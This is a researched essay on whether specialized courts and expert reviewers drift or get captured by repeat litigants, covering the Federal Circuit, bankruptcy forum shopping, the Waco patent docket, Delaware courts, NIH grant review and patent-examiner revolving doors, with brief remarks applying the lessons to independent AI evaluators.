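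In 2007 the Supreme Court decided *KSR v. Teleflex*, a case about Teleflex's patent on an adjustable gas pedal with an electronic sensor mounted on a fixed part. Adjustable pedals and pedals with electronic sensors already existed. The trial judge thought combining the two was obvious and ruled for KSR without a trial.

The Federal Circuit overturned that ruling, saying the judge had not identified a specific enough reason for an engineer to attach a sensor to the earlier adjustable pedal. The designer of that pedal was trying to solve a different problem, so in the court's view the earlier patent would not have led an engineer to the new combination.

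The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the trial judge. It reasoned that carmakers were switching from mechanical cables to electronic controls, so an ordinary engineer would have seen the benefit of adding a sensor to an existing adjustable pedal, whatever purpose the pedal was designed for. The justices relied on the Court's decisions from the 1960s and 1970s about patents that combine old elements. They accepted that looking for a reason to combine earlier inventions can help, but held that the Federal Circuit had applied the idea too rigidly.

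Research that Dreyfuss reviewed in 2008 found the Federal Circuit's decisions under its obviousness rule quite predictable, and predictability was one of Congress's goals. But she explained in 2010 that the predictable result usually favored the patent. After *KSR*, courts found patents obvious more often. Lemley cites an estimate by Ryan Holte and Ted Sichelman that the likelihood of that finding rose by about 10 percent in the Federal Circuit and 20 percent in the trial courts.

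*eBay v. MercExchange*, a case about injunctions decided a year earlier, is a clearer example of drift. The Federal Circuit had a firm rule that a patent owner who won a lawsuit was entitled to an order stopping the infringement. In other fields, judges weigh the circumstances before issuing such an order, and the Supreme Court held that patent cases should work the same way. Obviousness, the issue in the gas pedal case, comes up only in patent law, but courts in every field decide whether to grant injunctions, so the Federal Circuit's rule could be compared with an outside standard.

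### Expertise, experience and ideology

A specialized court might move in one direction because of what its judges learn on the job or because of the views they held before they arrived. Miller and Curry tried to separate these explanations using 324 votes by 21 judges in 108 obviousness cases from 1997 to 2007. They measured experience by a judge's years on the court and ideology by the politics of the appointing president.

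Expertise strengthened the influence of ideology on judges' votes, but experience did not. The experts, former patent attorneys with technical degrees, split along political lines, as the previous section described. The other judges leaned the opposite way, which the researchers' theory doesn't explain. A non-expert appointed by President Clinton had a predicted 33 percent chance of voting to strike down a patent, compared with 49 percent for one appointed by President Reagan. Long service did not make non-experts vote like the former patent attorneys. If that is right, a specialized court's direction depends more on who is appointed than on how long they serve.

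The finding rests on very few people, since only five of the 21 judges counted as experts. Only one of the five, Pauline Newman, was appointed by Reagan, and she was also the court's most frequent dissenter. The estimate for Reagan-appointed experts therefore depends heavily on one unusual judge, and on the assumption that the same fitted line applies to the others.

Later research supports a weaker version of the claim. In *Expertise, Ideology, and Dissent*, Gugliuzza, Nash and Rantanen (2025) found that expertise and ideology both help explain how the judges behave, but that ideology seems to mean something different on this court than on others. Their study covers separate opinions and dissents from 2008 to 2021, according to Crouch (2025).

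### Are the Supreme Court's reversals fair evidence?

Critics often cite the Federal Circuit's record in the Supreme Court. It lost all ten of its cases there between 2002 and 2009, as Samuelson notes in *Reviewing Four Decades of Supreme Court Patent Decisions* (2024). In *A Patent Reformist Supreme Court and Its Unearthed Precedent*, Ernst (2019) asks why a generalist court took the lead in reforming a field that Congress had given to specialists.

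The Federal Circuit's defenders reply that the Supreme Court chooses its cases. Managing IP's *Things are not as bad as they seem at the Federal Circuit* argued that the justices rarely take a case unless they strongly expect to reverse. Lemley counts 62 patent cases that the Supreme Court has decided since 1982, whereas litigants filed more than 700 patent appeals with the Federal Circuit in 2023 alone. The reversals are therefore a tiny and unrepresentative sample of the Federal Circuit's work.

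A single court makes this selection stronger. The Supreme Court often takes a case because two regional courts disagree, and then it has to side with one of them. With only one court, the main reason left to take a case is a suspicion that the court was wrong. Golden (2010) suggests that reversals of a partly specialized court may be close to inevitable.

This reply is persuasive about the overall reversal rate but less so about the pattern of reversals. *Myths and Reality of Patent Law at the Supreme Court* (Gugliuzza and Lemley, 2024) sorts four decades of decisions by subject. Apart from remedies, the justices agreed with the Federal Circuit 30 to 40 percent of the time on the central judge-made doctrines of patent law, which compares well with their treatment of other appeals courts. They agreed with it in only one of 16 cases about jurisdiction and procedure, and never about remedies.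 Case selection could explain that gap only if it were far stronger for procedure than for patent doctrine. The Federal Circuit did worst on subjects where its specialist knowledge was least relevant and where it could have followed other courts' rules.

Another defense is that Federal Circuit judges often dissented, which suggests that they didn't all think alike. The legal scholar Christopher Cotropia found that the court had one of the highest dissent rates in the country. In her reply, Dreyfuss pointed out that Judge Newman wrote 18 of the dissents he counted, while most of her colleagues wrote between three and seven. Dreyfuss also argued that the judges usually disagreed about how to read precedents and seldom about what patent policy should achieve. This defense has since weakened, as Lemley reports that the dissent rate fell from 10.2 percent in 2012 to 3.6 percent in 2024. Some of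 the fall reflects the absence of Newman, whom the court has suspended in a dispute over her fitness to serve.

The justices have no rival courts whose disagreements would show them which patent rules are in dispute, so they rely on others to identify the cases that matter. They often rely on the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court and whom they regularly ask whether to take a case. John Duffy described this influence in a 2010 article, *The Federal Circuit in the Shadow of the Solicitor General*. The office's lawyers work across all of federal law and can consult the Patent Office as well as agencies that deal with competition or medicine, so they offer a generalist's view informed by several kinds of specialist. In *KSR*, the government urged the justices to take the case and reverse.

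Gugliuzza and Lemley found that the Supreme Court justices adopted the Solicitor General's position more than 90 percent of the time on core patent issues such as validity and infringement. That doesn't prove the office persuaded them, because its lawyers may be good at predicting what the justices will do. The office also isn't neutral, because it represents an administration and its views on patents can change after an election.

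### Drift or a disagreement about policy?

The best evidence of drift comes from questions that also arise outside patent law, such as injunctions and procedure, because the Federal Circuit's rules on them can be compared with those of other courts. Scholars call the court's habit of making its own rules on such questions patent exceptionalism. The habit does not seem to have been confined to the court's early judges, since replacing them did not end the Supreme Court's reversals. Presidents Obama and Biden appointed eight new judges, many with broad experience of federal litigation, yet Samuelson notes that the Supreme Court has agreed with the Federal Circuit less often since 2014 than it did between 1995 and 2014.

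On questions specific to patents, the only outside standard for measuring drift is the Supreme Court's earlier decisions. Ernst examined 28 cases since 2000 in which the Supreme Court overruled the Federal Circuit. In 21 of them, the justices said the Federal Circuit had disregarded or narrowed their older precedents. These cases look like direct evidence of drift, but a judge who dislikes a rule can usually find an old case to cite against it, and Ernst suspects that the justices' policy preferences also played a part.

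How strong patents should be is a policy question that comparing legal rules can't answer. Hou and colleagues estimate that the court's rulings raised the commercial value of patents by 11.7 percent, while the quality of the inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, did not improve. That would be bad for the public, but the gain to owners is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval for commercial value runs from a fall of 2.8 percent to a rise of 48.4 percent.

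By 2011 the court had turned forcefully against strong patent enforcement, according to *"Reform" Arrives in Patent Enforcement* (Farrand, Weisberg and colleagues, 2011), which attributes the change to pressure from businesses, scholars, the Supreme Court and Congress. A specialized court can evidently change course under enough outside pressure.

Lemley describes patent law since about 2018 as settled. He counts only two important Supreme Court decisions on its substance in the past decade, both of which unanimously upheld the Federal Circuit. The full Federal Circuit had heard only two patent cases in seven years. Lemley welcomes the calm because businesses can plan around stable rules. The calm could also mean that fewer people are testing whether the rules are right. The low rate of dissent is consistent with either settled law or less testing of it.

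Reformers disagree about how much of the problem lies in the Federal Circuit's structure. Dreyfuss wants its judges to explain the policy reasons for their rulings, which would require no new law. Bock suggests reorganizing the court so that its judges can more easily recognize and correct their own mistakes. Craig Nard and John Duffy went further in 2007 and proposed letting at least one other appeals court hear patent cases. That would restore some of the competition between courts, but also some of the inconsistency that led Congress to create the Federal Circuit.

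## Do frequent litigants capture specialized courts?

Capture requires someone who benefits, unlike drift, which can happen without anyone pushing for it. The parties most often suspected are repeat players, whether agencies, companies or law firms. Critics of specialized courts claim that repeat players do better in any court and that specialization increases their advantage. Repeat players might gain influence by helping to choose the judges, by shaping the judges' views through constant contact, or by taking their cases to whichever court treats them best.

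### Why repeat players tend to win

The legal scholar Marc Galanter set out the general argument in his 1974 paper *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, which contrasts repeat players, who go to court often, with "one-shotters", who go rarely. Someone getting divorced or making a claim after a car accident is usually a one-shotter, while an insurance company or a prosecutor is a repeat player. A pure repeat player has little at stake in any single case and enough money to pursue its long-term interests.

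Some of the repeat player's advantages predate the lawsuit, since it often wrote the contract in dispute. Others come from familiarity. Galanter cites a small claims court whose clerk scheduled cases so that one or two large creditors appeared each day. The clerk got to know their representatives and tended to believe them over debtors, who were strangers.

Repeat players can also choose which cases produce precedents. Suppose an insurer faces ten similar lawsuits and expects to lose five of them. It can settle those five and fight the others, so that the courts publish five rulings, all in its favor. Settling makes sense for those plaintiffs, who need the money and will never bring such a case again, but the precedents come to favor the insurer even if every judge is fair.

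Galanter presented all this as conjecture, and later researchers tested it mostly in generalist courts. Songer, Sheehan and Haire, in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, sampled published decisions of the federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988. These courts affirmed 72 percent of the decisions in the sample, so raw win rates mostly reflect who won at trial. The researchers therefore used net advantage, which is how often a type of litigant wins its own appeals minus how often opponents win appeals against it. A litigant that won 50 percent of its own appeals and lost 20 percent of those brought against it would score +30.

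Repeat players with substantial resources won more often throughout the period, whatever the judges' politics. The federal government did especially well. In an earlier study of 1986 decisions from three of these courts, its net advantage was about +45, compared with +2 for businesses and −18 for individuals. At the US Supreme Court, by contrast, poor people did better than state governments, and results depended more on the justices' politics.

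Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, argued that nobody had shown that repetition itself explains these results. Repeat players are usually also rich or powerful, and the most successful one, the government, appoints the judges. Criminal defendants who keep returning to court do worse than first-timers. Government lawyers may win more appeals simply because they have more possible cases than they can pursue and drop the weak ones. Businesses won 31 percent of their own appeals in the 1925–1988 sample, not much more than the 26 percent for individuals.

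In *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Szmer and Songer later used statistics and interviews with more than 60 appeals judges to identify one mechanism behind repeat players' advantage. Repeat players hire better lawyers, who independently improve their chances. This advantage comes from money and experience, and can exist even if the judges aren't biased.

### Does specialization increase the advantage?

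Baum's example of the insurance company showed why an interest group has more to gain from influencing appointments to a specialized court. *Specialized Adjudication* (Dreyfuss, 1990) adds that the group would face less interference there, because few outsiders care who gets the job. Regular litigants are also more likely to know all the judges, understand the court's peculiar rules and recognize a good case for changing the law.

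A court may adopt an interest group's position because the group is right, so capture is hard to prove. Dreyfuss therefore judged specialized courts largely by whether litigants, legislators and scholars were satisfied with them. Their satisfaction is a reasonable measure of public acceptance, but this test would miss a captured court if the losing parties were too scattered to complain. A stronger test compares a specialized court with a generalist court that hears the same kind of case, or with itself before and after its membership changes. Baum's 1977 study of the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals makes both comparisons.

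### Appointments to the patent appeals court

This five-judge court began hearing appeals from the Patent Office in 1929. Congress gave it these appeals to relieve another court's backlog, and hardly anyone considered how the move might affect patent policy. An inventor whose application the Patent Office rejected could appeal to the specialized court or sue in the ordinary federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Baum counted the specialized court's decisions in such cases through 1975, compared its legal positions with those of generalist courts, and interviewed 21 people who had worked with the court or watched it closely.

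Although the court was specialized, none of the ten judges who served in its first 27 years had visible experience in patent law before joining, and seven were former members of Congress. One observer called the court a "retirement home." During that period, it overturned the Patent Office at least in part in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, and its standards resembled those of the generalist courts.

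Patent lawyers had assumed that presidents would always use these seats as political rewards, so they had not campaigned for them. They changed their minds under President Eisenhower, whose administration listened to lawyers' organizations about judicial appointments. In 1956 he appointed Giles Rich, a patent attorney who was determined to change the court, and in 1959 he appointed another patent attorney. Baum sorted the court's decisions by the background of the judge who wrote the opinion:

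| Period | Overturned at least in part, patent attorneys | Overturned at least in part, other judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–56 | None on the court | 24% |
| 1956–59 | 44% (32 opinions) | 42% |
| 1959–62 | 41% | 37% |
| 1962–68 | 47% | 33% |
| 1968–75 | 46% | 38% |

Rich's colleagues overturned about a quarter of Patent Office decisions before he arrived and about two-fifths soon afterward, a change almost as large as that in the court's overall rate. A couple of committed specialists can evidently shift a small court without holding a majority.

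Baum considered other explanations. Congress had rewritten the patent statute in 1952, with the patent bar's support, but this did not make the generalist courts lastingly more favorable to patent applicants. He also found no visible change in the applications, in the Patent Office's policies or in which cases applicants appealed. From 1961 to 1975, judges on the generalist court in Washington overturned the Patent Office about half as often as the specialized court did, excluding decisions by a retired member of the specialized court. Applicants noticed the difference and shifted toward the specialized court. They had divided their cases almost evenly between the two courts in 1960 and 1961, but in 1974 and 1975 they filed 148 appeals in the specialized court and 29 suits in the generalist one.

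This is strong evidence that appointments changed outcomes, and Baum's account explains how the patent bar's lobbying helped bring those appointments about. The evidence does not prove that the new rulings were wrong. The bar also needed luck, because Presidents Kennedy and Johnson ignored its requests and President Nixon largely accepted them. The appointments had lasting effects because the Federal Circuit adopted this court's precedents in 1982, including positions that patent attorneys on the bench had helped to write.

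The Patent Office was the main repeat player, defending every one of these appeals, yet it fared worse over time. No private attorney appeared more than twice in the 1971–72 term. But the patent bar was organized and had a shared interest, which mattered more than how often any one lawyer came to court.

### Constant contact

The early patent court suggests that repeated contact with the same litigants is not enough to capture a court. Its judges knew little about patents and heard from the same agency and the same small profession for nearly three decades, yet they ruled much as generalist judges did. Baum thinks they deferred to the Patent Office because it was an expert agency, as the generalist court in Washington did.

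He found one possible effect. In the 1940s, the Supreme Court called for stricter patent standards, and the specialized court alone read those decisions narrowly. The Patent Office and the patent bar both favored that reading. They argued over individual applications, but both believed in the patent system, and nobody in these cases represented the companies that a new patent might hurt. Contact may do the most harm when both regular parties agree and the people who would object are absent. The same could happen in AI testing if the evaluator and the developer share an assumption about which risks matter.

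Contact with the patent bar probably became more important after 1956. Baum notes that the bar served as a reference group for the former patent attorneys on the court, some of whom stayed in touch with it outside the courtroom. These judges had no need to please future employers, because they served for life and treated the job as their last. Patent examiners have very different incentives in this respect. Baum considered contact less important than appointments, and the decisions he counted support that view.

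The Commerce Court, which lasted from 1910 to 1913, is a more dramatic but less informative case. President Taft wanted a single expert court to review orders of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that regulated railroads. Opponents predicted that railroads would control it. According to the encyclopedia article *Commerce Court*, the commission at first accepted the court but turned against it after losing several important cases there. Shippers, who paid the railroads' rates, thought the judges favored the railroads.

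The Supreme Court soon added to the doubts about the Commerce Court. By Dreyfuss's count, it reviewed five of that court's decisions in 1912 and upheld one. The two courts disagreed partly over the Commerce Court's attempts to expand its powers, which could reflect ambition as much as sympathy for railroads.

The House impeached Robert Archbald, a Commerce Court judge, for corruption in July 1912. The 13 charges included soliciting gifts from litigants and attorneys, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Commerce Court Judge Is Impeached, Convicted*. The Senate convicted him on five of them in January 1913 and removed him. The Federal Judicial Center's *Commerce Court, 1910-1913* explains that Congress abolished the court that October and that its remaining judges kept their seats on the courts of appeals.

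Archbald's conviction shows misconduct by one judge of five, but not that railroads had captured the others. The court closed too soon for years of familiarity with the railroads to have changed the judges' outlook. Another encyclopedia article, *Commerce, Court of*, says only that the court "appeared unduly solicitous for railroad interests". That appearance was enough to end the court, because Congress had been divided about it from the beginning and it had little public trust to protect it once a judge was disgraced.

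### Courts that compete for bankruptcies

A litigant who can choose among courts may not need to influence any particular judge. Baum mentions justices of the peace, minor local judges whom some states paid by the case. Some of these judges adopted policies that pleased merchants and the police, who brought most of their cases.

Federal bankruptcy judges earn a fixed salary, but they too can attract or repel cases. A large company can usually file where it is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or main assets, or where an affiliate has already filed. In *Courting Failure* (2005), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that some courts were competing for these filings. According to Ayotte and Skeel's review of the book, he claims that a company's managers and lawyers act as "case placers," and that courts favor them to win prestige for themselves and income for the local economy. Even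 if a company goes bankrupt only once, its law firm will soon be choosing a court for another client.

Delaware's federal bankruptcy court was LoPucki's main example. He told LawFuel that no companies shopped their cases there in the 1980s, but that by 1996 it had 87 percent of large cases. He reported in a 2007 blog post, *The Delaware Thing*, that companies reorganized there from 1991 to 1996 returned to bankruptcy at seven times the rate of companies reorganized elsewhere. When other courts copied Delaware's methods in the late 1990s, their refiling rates also rose.

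LoPucki called this corruption, meaning that judges had knowingly put attracting future filings ahead of what they believed was right. He admitted that he could not observe their motives and was inferring them from the pattern of decisions. Some lawyers saw the same pattern, and LoPucki and Doherty quote one who told a federal commission that forum shopping suggested "that the bankruptcy courts were for sale." This testimony is good evidence of how the system looked to people who used it, but it is weak evidence of what any judge was thinking.

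Critics have generally accepted LoPucki's figures but disputed what they mean. A second bankruptcy may mean that the first court approved a bad plan to please managers, or that it gave a weak company another chance when a stricter court would have closed it. In 2025, economists found support for the more favorable view by comparing similar companies in a state next to Delaware, where those closer to the border were more likely to file in Delaware. They estimated that filing in Delaware prevented closures, shortened bankruptcies, increased what creditors recovered and raised later employment by 62 percent. By these estimates, a court can give case placers what they want without everyone else losing. Both sets of findings could be right, because if Delaware rescued more weak companies, some of them would be expected to fail again.

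### The Houston panel

In 2016 Houston's bankruptcy court made its judge assignments unusually predictable by sending large, complex cases to a panel of two judges, David Jones and Marvin Isgur. A company that filed there had a one-in-two chance of getting either. Houston soon became one of the country's leading places for corporate bankruptcies. The law professor Adam Levitin calculated that Jones alone received 39 percent of the large public-company cases filed nationwide in 2020. Strom (2023) reported in *Chapter 11 'Corruption' Critic Exits as Forum Shoppers Shift* that three of the country's 375 bankruptcy judges had heard more than half of the largest cases in recent years.

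Six months after that article, Jones announced his resignation. He had been living with a lawyer who was a partner for several years at Jackson Walker, a Texas firm that regularly appeared in his court, and he had not disclosed the relationship. He had also approved fees for the firm. The head of the regional appeals court filed a misconduct complaint against him, and the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, asked courts to make the firm return millions of dollars. The firm said it had acted properly.

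The undisclosed tie is a serious failure of independence whether or not it changed any ruling, but it doesn't prove that Houston's judges generally favored those who choose where to file cases. A judge in any court can hide a relationship, but the panel increased the damage because one judge handled so much of the nation's bankruptcy business.

Courts have responded unevenly. In December 2021, New York's federal bankruptcy court began assigning its largest cases at random among all its judges, after companies had been filing at a suburban courthouse with a single bankruptcy judge. Houston's bankruptcy court kept its panel but changed the judges on it. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed limits on where companies can file, but none has become law.

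Choosing Houston doesn't guarantee a friendly result either. Johnson & Johnson tried three times to settle lawsuits over its talc products through a subsidiary's bankruptcy. After failing in New Jersey, it took the third attempt to Houston. Judge Christopher Lopez, who had joined the panel, rejected the roughly $9 billion plan in March 2025.

### One judge in Waco

Patent owners had an even more predictable option in Waco, Texas, where the federal courthouse had one district judge. Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, took that position in 2018 and publicly encouraged patent owners to file there. Waco had previously received a handful of patent suits a year, but by 2021 it received nearly a quarter of all those filed in the United States.

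Judge Albright and the patent owners who filed thousands of cases with him created a specialized court without anyone having to lobby for it. He offered fast schedules and seldom paused a lawsuit while the Patent Office reconsidered the patent, and patent owners valued both. Technology companies often asked him to send their cases to California, where many of their witnesses and documents were. He frequently refused, and the Federal Circuit repeatedly ordered him to transfer them.

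Those orders are better evidence of a tilt than ordinary reversals would be. The Federal Circuit could step in at that stage only if it found a clear abuse of discretion, a much harder standard to meet than simple disagreement. But the orders concern where cases should be heard, so they don't show that Albright favored patent owners in deciding whether patents were valid or infringed.

In November 2021, two senators complained about the concentration of cases. In July 2022, the chief judge of Albright's district ordered that new Waco patent cases be randomly assigned among a dozen judges across the district. Filings there fell sharply. Many patent owners turned to the neighboring Eastern District of Texas, which had been the most popular patent court before Waco and was again from 2023 through 2025. Patent owners could no longer be certain of getting Albright, but they could still look for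 another court they preferred.

### Delaware's Court of Chancery

Delaware's Court of Chancery, a state court separate from the bankruptcy court there, has few judges and many frequent litigants. More than half of large American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, and this court hears many of the disputes between their managers and shareholders. Yet Dreyfuss (1995), in *Forums of the Future*, found little sign of capture.

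She credited the balance between the parties. Individual shareholders may sue only once, but the lawyers who represent them return regularly and can match the companies' lawyers in skill, so each side can offset the other's influence on appointments. A company trying to buy a rival this year may also be resisting a takeover next year, so it has reason to want good takeover rules rather than rules that always favor buyers. And managers who need outside investors have some reason to want a court that shareholders trust.

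Litigants are less likely to change sides in disputes about controlling shareholders. A founder who controls a company nearly always wants more freedom to make deals with it, and the other shareholders nearly always want protection. In January 2024 the court struck down Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, then worth about $56 billion, after finding that he had controlled the process that produced it. Tesla's shareholders then approved moving the company's legal home to Texas. Other companies left or threatened to leave, which worried Delaware because it gets a large share of its revenue from incorporation.

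In March 2025, Delaware's legislature changed the law to protect most deals with a controlling shareholder from challenge if either a committee of independent directors or the other shareholders approve them. The court had previously required both approvals for the strongest protection. The new law also limited shareholders' access to company records, which their lawyers use to build cases. Delaware's Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package in December 2025 and upheld the new law in early 2026.

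None of this shows that companies captured the Chancery judges. The judges had ruled against one of the most powerful people in business, and the legislature, rather than the court, then came under pressure. The shareholders' lawyers were equal opponents in court but could make no comparable threat, because managers and controlling shareholders have far more say over where a company is incorporated.

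Texas opened a specialized business court in 2024, and in 2025 it let companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the stock, that shareholders must own before suing on the company's behalf. At a large company, 3 percent can be worth billions of dollars. Dreyfuss had warned thirty years earlier that states competing for business might favor the companies that use these courts over employees, consumers and investors.

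### When the risk is highest

Three conditions recur in these cases, though few of the courts met all of them:

| Court | One organized side | Number of judges | Can a party choose the court? | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent appeals court before 1956 | Neither side sought appointments | 5 | Applicants had two options | Little sign of capture |
| Patent appeals court after 1956 | Patent bar | 5 | Applicants had two options | Appointments changed rulings |
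| Commerce Court | Disputed | 5 | No | One corrupt judge, wider bias unproven |
| Houston bankruptcy panel | Companies' managers and lawyers | 2 | Yes | Undisclosed tie, effect on rulings unproven |
| Waco patent docket | Patent owners, loosely | 1 | Yes | Judge sought cases and wrongly kept some |
| Delaware Chancery | No, both sides organized | Fewer than 10 | Yes, by incorporating elsewhere | Threat of exit helped change the statute |

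A small bench makes each appointment more valuable and a private relationship like the one in Houston more damaging, but it is not enough on its own to cause capture. The patent appeals court had five judges both before and after 1956, and its rulings changed only when one side organized to influence who was appointed.

An organized opponent helps only where it can take part. The US surveillance court normally hears only from the government, so its judges can't rely on an opposing lawyer to point out weak arguments. Shareholders' lawyers could answer companies in Delaware's courtrooms but had less power in the competition between states. A review body for AI would need to protect its hearings and its rules from one-sided pressure.

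The choice of forum may be the easiest condition to change. Random assignment in Waco meant that litigants could no longer be certain of getting a particular judge, and it didn't make any judge less expert. But it works poorly if a party can move to a different court. AI developers can often choose their outside reviewers, so random assignment among evaluators would do little if a developer could reject the whole group and hire someone else.

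## When does a reviewer's bias outweigh the reviewer's expertise?

A biased reviewer may still be the best one available. The patent attorneys who joined the early patent appeals court made its rulings more favorable to applicants, but they presumably understood patents better than the former members of Congress who had sat there before. Court records can't show whether their expertise outweighed their bias. Grant panels and patent offices are easier to study because they make thousands of similar decisions, and later citations give a rough measure of how good each project or invention was.

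### Separating what reviewers know from what they prefer

A grant panel might fund scientists in its members' own fields more often than other scientists. Favoritism would produce that pattern, but so could expertise, because reviewers can vouch more confidently for work they understand. Counting who got funded would not be enough to distinguish favoritism from expertise.

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li modeled a reviewer advising a committee that wants to fund any application whose expected quality is above some bar, U. A reviewer from another field recommends applications that seem to be above the bar, but can judge their quality only roughly. A reviewer from the applicant's own field can judge quality more precisely, but also gets a private benefit, B, from seeing related work funded, and so recommends anything above U − B. If the bar were 70 points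 and the benefit were 5 points, this reviewer would also recommend applications between 65 and 70, which the committee would not want to fund.

When the reviewer's bias, B, is small, the committee still does best to follow the reviewer's advice. As B grows, more undeserving applications get through, until the recommendations are so uninformative that the committee ignores them and loses the benefit of the reviewer's knowledge.

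Bias raises the chance of funding for applicants in the reviewer's field, whatever the quality of their work. Expertise makes that chance depend more on quality, so a knowledgeable reviewer helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones. To measure both effects, a researcher needs a measure of quality for every application, including the rejected ones.

### Grant review at the National Institutes of Health

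Li found such a measure at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The study covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the R01, a research grant worth $1.7 million on average. Committees of about 30 scientists judge the applications. Applicants must show so much preliminary work that they can often publish it even if the NIH turns them down. Li matched the title of each application to papers on the same topic that the applicant published within a year of the review, then counted the citations those papers later received. The grant is unlikely to have paid for work published so soon. To check this, Li compared funded and unfunded applications with the same score, and the funded ones did no better on this measure.

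NIH rules already kept reviewers from judging their coauthors, colleagues, advisers and advisees, so Li studied a looser tie. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so this measure could confuse closeness with quality. To separate the two, Li used the difference between the committees' permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and the temporary reviewers who join them as needed. Permanent members have more influence. They typically take on eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary reviewers take one or two. But the two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times. Li could therefore compare applicants who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

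In the raw data, the average chance of funding was about 21 percent, and each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant was associated with a chance 3.3 percentage points higher. Most of that gap reflected better applicants. When Li controlled for applicants' records and the total number of close reviewers, the gap shrank to 0.7 points, or about 3 percent of the average chance.

Li attributes about 0.5 points of the effect to bias, because that part remained whatever the quality of the application. An application would have had to be about a quarter of a standard deviation better to gain as much. But committees also responded over 50 percent more strongly to differences in quality when the applicant was close to a permanent member. When Li followed the same applicants from one meeting to another, the quality of their applications hardly predicted funding unless a committee member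 had cited the applicant.

To compare the harm from bias with the value of knowledge, Li estimated what the committees would have funded if they had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else. Only 2.7 percent of applications would have changed status. The new set of funded projects would have produced 2 to 3 percent fewer citations and publications, so on balance the close reviewers helped. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the estimated loss from excluding close reviewers as around 3 percent.

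This net gain is small, and it reflects only the bias that remained after the NIH removed the most obvious conflicts of interest, so it doesn't justify letting scientists review their coauthors. Citations may also understate the harm from bias. If a whole field overrates its established names, it will probably cite them more too, and reviewers who favor them will appear to have good judgment. The average also combines very different committees. In the worst quarter to third of them, better applications were less likely to get funded, although some may have been pursuing other goals, such as supporting new investigators.

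Bias can also do harm that a study of submitted applications won't detect. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li says that researchers who expect a biased panel may put less work into their research and their applications. Li adds that in financial regulation, the harm from bias may well outweigh the benefit of expertise, but that nobody yet knows. The same is true of AI, where the harm could be greater than at the NIH. An AI evaluator who favors a developer could leave a dangerous fault unreported, while an NIH reviewer who favors a neighboring laboratory usually just funds a somewhat weaker project.

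### When close reviewers are harsher

Closeness to a field doesn't always make reviewers lenient. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real grant competition for ideas about endocrine-related disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school, some of whom worked on the disease and some who did not, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was judging it.

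A professional librarian described each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers compared these with the keywords on each reviewer's own papers. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals that more closely matched their own work. The closest matches scored about one point lower than the most distant ones, a large difference when scores typically varied by 2.6 points. Because proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, the lower scores were not simply due to worse proposals in the reviewers' own fields.

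Boudreau and colleagues think specialists give lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise because they notice more, and mostly notice problems, since a proposal's promise is easier to see than its flaws. Jealousy is another possible reason, as a reviewer might mark down a rival's idea, particularly a new one. But reviewers were no harsher toward proposals that were both close and novel than the separate effects of closeness and novelty would predict, and their scores didn't drop suddenly for the very closest work. The pattern was also much the same for senior and junior reviewers.

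That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because nobody measured how good the proposals were. If distant reviewers were merely less informed, one might also expect their scores to be more scattered, and they were not. Some indirect evidence suggests that the specialists were more discerning. When the researchers removed personal scoring habits from the closest reviewers' rankings, those rankings moved further from the group average, but only for the better proposals, where differences in quality are presumably subtle.

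Li found that reviewers helped applicants in their own field, while Boudreau found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals in theirs. Differences between the two settings could explain this. NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading and discussed it with colleagues, and the grants were large enough to affect the standing of a whole field. In Boudreau's experiment, reviewers worked alone on anonymous six-page proposals, and the first-round prizes were only $2,500. Perhaps knowledge makes reviewers more critical, loyalty and self-interest make them more generous, and which effect is stronger depends on the setting, though neither study tested this directly.

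If it is right, AI evaluators who know the technology well would judge a model harshly until they had some reason to want its developer to succeed. Hiding the developer's name might help when they review written evidence, such as a description of test methods, but it would do little when they have to use a well-known model for weeks.

### Reviewers who may want a job

Money is a stronger reason for leniency than shared interests, and Patent Office examiners, who decide applications, have a direct financial incentive to be lenient. Most inventors apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners and pay them much more than the Patent Office does. Every official letter about an application names both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

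Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million patent applications to the examiners who judged them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to their future employers. The lower figure accounts for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's overall success. Easy applications are unlikely to explain the gap, because the patent office assigns applications within each technical group more or less at random.

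An examiner might also have come to admire a firm's work and applied there for that reason. The researchers looked for patterns that admiration would not explain:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might equally have found a job.
- The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring. It averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and about 7 in weak ones.
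- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office did not.

The leniency affected patent quality too. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations than expected. Examiners also required fewer changes to these applications. Applicants usually have to add limiting words to their broadest claim before they get a patent. The average is about 65 words, but future employers added 11 to 14 fewer.

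Tabakovic and Wollmann think patent examiners could favor a possible employer without any deal, simply because they are reluctant to annoy it. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann works, the data alone can't show whether examiners approved more applications because they hoped for a job.

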